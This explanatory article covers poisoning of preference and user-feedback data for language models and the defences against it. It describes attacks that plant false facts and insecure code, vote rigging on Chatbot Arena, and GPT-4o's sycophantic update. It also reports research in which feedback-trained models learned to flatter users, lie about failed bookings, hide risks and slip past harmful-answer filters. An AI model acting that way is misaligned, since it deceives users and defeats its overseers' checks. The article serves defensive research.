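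Ordinary ratings gave only weak protection. When mixed with 2,000 of them, 1,000 poisoned ratings raised agreement from 27% to 85%. When mixed with 10,000, the same number raised it from 32% to 73%. Five times as much clean data reduced the increase from 58 percentage points to 41. The ordinary ratings were unrelated to the false reports, like the comparisons on other subjects that did nothing to counteract the flips in the earlier example of a brand preference. They also gave Zephyr little new to learn, because it had already trained on UltraFeedback.

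In another test, the attacker upvoted code that doesn't check whether it has connected to the genuine server. The model preferred the insecure code in 53% of cases, up from at most 3%. This experiment used about 2,000 poisoned ratings, or 40% of the data, although Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred are enough.

### How far the result extends

The multiple-choice tests overstate the effect most users would see. Even without poisoned ratings, Zephyr preferred the false news reports about a third of the time. In an expanded version of *LLM Hypnosis* for a 2026 workshop, Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues also let the model answer in its own words. It stated the invented fact in only 11% of these answers, compared with 65% agreement on the multiple-choice questions. For false news, the figures were 8% and 86.7%. A model can learn to assign a higher probability to a false statement than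 to a true one and still rarely produce it. The insecure code, however, did appear when the model wrote freely.

The original experiments used only KTO, so it was unclear whether the attack depended on that method. According to the abstract of the expanded *LLM Hypnosis*, the effects also persist under DPO. Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues also measured how often the attacker's request produced the false answer in other models. The rate was 43% for GPT-5 and 47% for Qwen 2.5, compared with 68% for Zephyr. Larger and newer models can therefore meet the condition of giving the false answer often but not always, though ratings may not change them as much as they changed Zephyr.

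Hilel and colleagues did not attack a deployed product, and they note that companies may already filter out such ratings. A widely used product would also receive far more feedback than their experiments used. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If only 1% of them rated one answer a week, OpenAI would receive 5 million ratings a week, and 200 poisoned ones would be 0.004% of that total instead of 10%. The experiments with 10,000 ordinary ratings can't show whether a fixed number of false ratings would still work at that scale.

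### Votes on model-comparison sites

Some websites collect ratings to rank models rather than train them. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Hiding the names is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite. The site then ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, a method that developers also use for reward models.

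*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that this anonymity is easy to break. The researchers collected 50 answers to each of many prompts from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to recognise a target model by its word choice. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most models.

A simulation then modeled an attacker who votes only when the classifier detects the target. Based on past votes from the site, the table shows what it would have taken to change some of the top positions.

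| Target model | Existing votes | Change in rank | False votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14,514 | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, experimental | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 77,509 | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The site picks the models at random, and the target comes up in only about one pair in 65, so the attacker needs far more prompts than votes. The attack is therefore more expensive and easier to notice than one would expect from the number of votes.

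An attacker can also change the target's rank without waiting for the target to appear, by voting on pairs of other models. This works because the Bradley–Terry model calculates every score from the same set of votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested such attacks on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. Hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's rank, far fewer than the attacker needed when voting only on pairs that included the target.

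Both studies simulated manipulation and did not alter the real leaderboard. Chatbot Arena's operators said in early 2025 that they knew of no attempts to manipulate it. They already had some protection against bots and were adding more when the first study came out. Each vote has the same form as a preference pair, so a developer who trained a reward model on manipulated votes would be training on flipped labels.

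### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

User ratings can also cause harm when nobody is attacking. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

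In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

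Adding user approval as a training signal can shift a model toward flattery even if every rating is sincere. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while user approval scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts half as much as the main signal, the frank answer has the higher total, 1.30 to 1.25. If the two count equally, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.7 to 1.6.

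OpenAI's account is good evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users contributed to the problem, but it does not show how much. The same update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

OpenAI did not test the update for sycophancy before release, and its other automated tests looked good. It had also given the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so they are likely to favour the same agreeable answers as the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

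### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk before the update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on these ratings with KTO, then collected ratings of its new answers.

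They created four situations in which a bad answer could earn a good rating:

| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

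Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In these tests, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the conversations about harmful desires, since many people would prefer honest advice. They therefore split those users into a susceptible group, who approved of encouragement, and the rest, who did not. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

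A small minority can have this effect because the model can treat users differently. Encouraging everyone would lose the approval of 98% of users, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can give each group the answers it prefers and earn high ratings from both. The prompts described each user's character, including traits such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot for susceptible users. But the targeting also occurred when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

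Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, with the user's characteristics as the trigger. Like other backdoors, it was hard to find with general tests. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers suggest that users could also plant such a backdoor deliberately, by rewarding harmful behaviour that the model then shows only to people with a matching profile.

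Paid annotators are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm, with mixed results. They first added ordinary safety data to the training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the conversations about harmful desires. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could make a developer wrongly believe that the problem was solved.

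They also had GPT-4o-mini check each conversation and remove those where the answer seemed harmful. This often helped, but it did not reliably stop the behaviour, and the model sometimes learned a subtler version. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about the failed booking, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

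The study shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic, especially when users asked for advice. Still, the 2% result means that the problem can arise even if most users don't behave like the simulated ones.

A developer who keeps only the user ratings that a judge model agrees with may discard corrections that only the user could have supplied. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without seeing a user's feedback. The revisions based on feedback fixed the user's problem significantly more often. But when the fix was possible only because of the feedback, judge models often preferred the answer that still contained the problem.

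## Limiting what any one contributor can change

A developer who pays for preference labels can ask several people to judge each comparison and keep the majority's choice. Suppose a share a of the raters is malicious and the developer assigns three raters to each comparison at random. At least two of the three are malicious with probability

a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 3a² − 2a³.

If a is 5%, this comes to 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single rater. Using five raters lowers it to about 0.1% but costs five times as much as using one.

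This calculation assumes that honest raters always agree. In the earlier brand example, 30% of honest votes go against the brand. If 5% of raters are attackers who always vote against it, the share of votes against it rises to 33.5%. With three raters per comparison, the majority then goes against the brand in 26.1% of comparisons, up from 21.6%. This increase of 4.5 percentage points is larger than the 3.5 points the attackers would gain with single ratings. With three raters, voting weakens the attack only when fewer than about 21% of honest votes disagree with the majority.

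The calculation also depends on random assignment. Suppose 1,000 raters, 50 of them malicious, each label 300 comparisons in a dataset of 100,000. Under random assignment, about 725 comparisons get a malicious majority, and these are spread across all subjects. If raters can choose their tasks and the malicious ones work in pairs, they can control 7,500 comparisons. A single pair could control all 100 comparisons that involve the brand.

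Majority voting usually can't be used to check user feedback, because each conversation has only one rater. If 5% of ratings are malicious, 5% of the labels are too, and the malicious users also choose what their conversations are about. A company could show the conversations to other raters, but this costs money, exposes private conversations, and relies on people who may not know whether the answer solved the user's problem.

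Even with paid raters, developers do not always filter by agreement. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the Anthropic researchers who collected preference data in 2022 banned only a few raters, whose work was very poor. They hoped that a varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked one.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

A majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their example was patient records. The method starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority votes, and alternates between two steps:

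- Compare each rater's labels with the current guess to estimate how often that rater gives each label for each true answer.
- Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is for every item.

Suppose rater A is right 90% of the time and raters B and C 60% of the time, and both answers start out equally likely. A prefers the first answer, while B and C prefer the second. The odds in favour of the first are

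(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 4,

so the method sides with A, against the majority, with 80% confidence.

Crude sabotage does little damage to methods that model each rater's reliability, since a rater who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time. In a simulation in *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), two such methods kept their accuracy until about 35% of the workers were adversaries, although results varied more between runs as the share of adversaries grew. A simpler weighted vote did worse than an unweighted one once adversaries reached about 30%.

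A patient attacker would instead label honestly on every subject except the brand. If rater A is such an attacker, A's 90% record is enough to outvote two honest raters without help, whereas A would need an accomplice under a plain majority vote. The weakness is the assumption that a rater is equally accurate on all items. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) makes the same point about honest workers. The Dawid–Skene method beats majority voting when a few experts work among many spammers, but does worse when workers are expert in only one type of item.

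Attackers who coordinate are even harder to defend against. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), malicious workers made up 10% of the total and badly distorted the numerical estimates of a method that weights workers by reliability. Removing workers whose data had a suspicious influence on the result substantially reduced the error. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) proposes sorting workers into honest and adversarial groups, then combining the adversarial group's labels so that they count as one extra worker.

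Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid–Skene method to language models. They also gave less weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters disagreed. On 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, this raised Llama 3 8B's win rate on a set of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6% with DPO. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. The annotators were honest, so the test measures how well the method handles disagreement but not deliberate attacks.

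The method needs several ratings per comparison and many ratings per person. The lowest reliability scores in Huang and colleagues' data mostly belonged to annotators who had labeled very little. If an attacker used many new accounts, each would look much like one of these annotators.

### Test questions and limits on accounts

Developers can mix in test questions, also called golden questions, whose answers they already know. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a poor annotator as someone who sometimes stops paying attention and picks at random. Developers can easily catch this person with test questions, because someone picking at random between two options would get all ten questions right only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

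Test questions are much less likely to catch a rater who lies only about one brand. If the brand appears in 0.1% of comparisons, 100 randomly chosen test questions have about a 10% chance of including it. The real chance is probably lower, because developers want test questions with clear answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) selects the comparisons whose answers are most certain, which would exclude one that splits honest raters 70 to 30.

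Colluding workers can also pool what they have seen to infer which tasks are test questions, then answer carefully only on those. Checco, Bates and Demartini describe this attack, which exploits the limited number of test questions, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*.

A developer who checks some of the finished work need not assume that most raters are honest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) proves that a small number of the developer's own judgments can replace that assumption, even if the dishonest raters collude and know how the others behave. The proof guarantees the average quality of the items selected as best, so an attacker who cares about 100 items in 100,000 could succeed without moving that average much.

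A company can cap each account's influence without estimating how honest its user is. In experiments by Hilel and colleagues, 200 poisoned ratings taught a model an invented fact. If the company used at most ten ratings from each account, the attacker would need 20 accounts. A cap on each account's ratings of a single subject could be stricter, since honest users rarely rate the same subject hundreds of times. But the attacker's cost rises only in proportion to the number of accounts, and Gmail's spammers were already creating thousands automatically.

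*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) provides some evidence for limiting prolific contributors. The experiment added workers who answered every task, either at random or by agreeing on one random label. A vote that corrected for uneven participation performed better than a plain majority vote, especially against the colluding workers. The correction would presumably work less well against attackers who spread their labels over many accounts that each label only a few tasks.

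A developer could also adapt a method used to certify classifiers against poisoning: train many models separately and assign all of an account's ratings to one of them, so that the account can change only one vote. This suits reward models better than policies, because a policy's free-form answers are hard to combine by voting.

### Losses that assume random flips

Other defences leave the contributors alone and change the training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance flips every label with the same known probability ε. If ℓ(m) is the ordinary preference loss for a margin m, their corrected loss is

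[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] ÷ (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. Since flipping a label adds m to the loss, the formula simplifies to

ℓ(m) − εm ÷ (1 − 2ε).

The correction pushes the model further towards every recorded label, right or wrong. Under random noise, correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the extra push offsets the effect of the noise.

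In the brand example, random flips at a rate of 10% would leave about 66 of the 100 labels in favour of the brand instead of 70. Ordinary training would fit a weight of 0.66, and the corrected loss would restore it to 0.85. If an attacker instead flips 40 of the 70 favourable labels, 30 remain, and ordinary training gives a weight of −0.85. The corrected loss treats some of those 30 honest labels as noise and gives −1.10, so it strengthens the attack.

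Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The average sentiment score was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as with clean labels. In theory, when a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, reaching a given accuracy takes about 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with clean data, which is 1.6 times at 10% noise and 25 times at 40%.

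### Removing the comparisons that could do the most damage

Yang and colleagues showed how an attacker can choose which preference labels to flip, using the fixed gradient shift each flip causes. They also designed defences that score each comparison by the length of that shift. Swapping the two answers reverses the shift's direction but not its length, so an attacker can't hide a comparison by flipping it.

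Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of flips the defender expects. It makes no attempt to work out which labels are false. Soft-Trim-K keeps those comparisons but gives the one ranked j a weight of

exp(−(K + 1 − j) ÷ τ).

The top-ranked comparison gets the least weight, and a smaller τ brings the method closer to outright removal.

Either defence can go wrong in two ways. Discarding honest comparisons changes what the model learns even if nobody attacks, and some flipped labels may survive. Let N be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K highest scores, and s the next highest score. For Trim-K, the resulting changes in the average gradient are at most

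bias from the defence: (S + Ks) ÷ N

surviving attack: Ks ÷ (N − K).

Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and K is 100. The top 100 each score 1.5, and the next highest score is 0.5. Without a defence, 100 flips could shift the gradient by up to S ÷ N, or 0.15. With trimming, the surviving attack can shift it by at most 0.06, but the bias from trimming can add up to 0.20. The guaranteed limit with trimming is therefore 0.26, which is worse than the limit without it. This is true for any dataset, because the bias limit is never smaller than S ÷ N. The actual bias may be far below its limit, so experiments are needed to find out whether trimming helps.

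Yang and colleagues also prove that the trained weights stay within a fixed distance of those from clean training, however long training lasts. That distance is the gradient error divided by the curvature of the loss. The curvature can be very small, which makes the distance large, so they offer versions that penalize moving away from the reference policy. The penalty increases the curvature but adds bias. All the guarantees require a log-linear policy, weights that stay within a bounded region, and a K at least as large as the true number of flips.

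Their main test used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 30% of them, which they describe as a severe stress test. The table gives the KL divergence between the policy trained on clean data and each defended policy, measured over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Zero means the two policies are the same. The targeted attack selected flips that together pushed the policy towards a chosen target.

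| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with largest shifts | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
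| Random-flip loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The random-flip loss was the best method against random flips and by far the worst against targeted ones. Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons it removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, along with many honest ones, and did worse than plain DPO. The penalty provided most of the protection against that attack, and trimming reduced the remaining divergence by 9%. A method designed for differences between groups of raters did slightly better, at 0.103, but it scored 0.096 even without an attack.

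Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K have zeros in the "no attack" column because K was set to zero there, on the assumption that the defender knows there is no attack. When Yang and colleagues set K to 48,000 on clean data, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. The 0.018 matches Trim-K's result against the largest shifts, where it removed every flipped label and only the bias remained.

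They repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 comparisons from three datasets. These figures are based on only two answers per prompt, so they are not on the same scale as those in the previous table.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
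| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty left the policy about two to three times as far from the clean policy as plain DPO did. At 10%, it was still worse on two of the three datasets and about equal on the third. Most published attacks on preference data flip 5% or less, so a developer would probably lose more from this defence than from a targeted attack of that size. The defence is better suited to a dataset from a source the developer has strong reason to distrust.

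Choosing K is also difficult. Yang and colleagues picked the best K by comparing each result with the clean policy, which a real defender does not have. In 21 of 36 cases, the best K was below the true number of flips, where the guarantee no longer applies. When they replaced the log-linear policy with a small neural network and flipped 30% of labels, Trim-K with the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.213 to 0.115, but the proofs do not cover such models.

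### Checks on the trained model and its data

A developer can compare each new model with the previous one before release. If an attack has cut recommendations of a brand from 70% of answers to 30%, 100 answers from each model will show the change clearly. But the test has to include that brand, and to detect a backdoor it also has to include the trigger. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o.

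A developer can also roll back a bad update, as OpenAI did. Someone has to notice the problem first, and the developer needs a saved model from before the attack. The rollback also leaves the bad ratings in the dataset, where the next training run could use them.

To delete a dishonest account's ratings and retrain, the developer needs a record of which account supplied each rating, when, and for which version of the model. Privacy measures can make this harder. Anthropic, for example, removes the link to a user's ID before training on rated conversations, so it would have to apply any per-user cap or reliability check before that step. File fingerprints, which protect image datasets from later tampering, show only that a rating has not changed since the company stored it. Merging models trained on different contributors' ratings might weaken a backdoor without identifying anyone, as merging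 did for one kind of poisoned judge model.

Outside annotators could also veto user ratings, as a language model did in the filtering test by Williams and colleagues. In another version of their study, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, they warn that vetoes can make harmful behaviour harder to detect. A veto penalises only harm that the annotator recognises, so training can favour harm that the annotator misses.

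Many developers train models on mathematics and code using fixed checks, which need no preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* therefore describes this kind of training as essentially robust to preference poisoning, except when untrusted computers generate the answers used in training. Most chatbot requests have no fixed check.

| Method | What the defender must know or have | Attack that gets past it |
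|---|---|---|
| Repeated rating | Several independent raters per item, assigned at random | Raters who choose items together |
| Reliability estimates | Rater identities and many ratings from each | Honest work except on the target |
| Test questions | Some correct answers | Lies on subjects the questions leave out |
| Account caps | Which accounts belong to the same person | Many accounts |
| Random-flip loss | The rate of random errors | Chosen flips |
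| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | An upper limit on flips, and the model's features | Flips with smaller shifts that add up |
| Tests before release | Which behaviour to look for | An unexpected subject or trigger |
| Vetoes | An annotator who can recognise a bad answer | Harm that looks acceptable |
| Deletion and rollback | The source of each rating, and an earlier model | An attack nobody notices |

### The cost of discarding user feedback

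A company could also avoid poisoned ratings by not training on user ratings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide some evidence of what it would lose, by comparing answers revised with and without user feedback. In 1,000 real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% with the feedback and 26% without it.

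Even very brief feedback helped. In a separate test, researchers planted errors in good answers and told the model only that something was wrong, which is close to what a thumbs-down conveys. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 49% to 60%, and Gemini's from 86% to 90%. When the feedback explained how to fix the error, the rates were 81% and 96%.

These experiments revised individual answers and did not train a model on the feedback, so the benefit for training could be larger or smaller. The automatic grader agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations, so those figures are less certain than the ones for planted errors. The feedback also came from users who presumably wanted a better answer.

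Filtering the feedback through a judge model would lose some of this benefit, since the judge preferred the fixed answer in only 34% of the real conversations where Gemini needed the user's help. A reviewer who sees the user's explanation can check whether the complaint is true, which a thumbs-down alone does not allow. Written corrections may therefore be safer to keep than clicks, although someone still has to check them.
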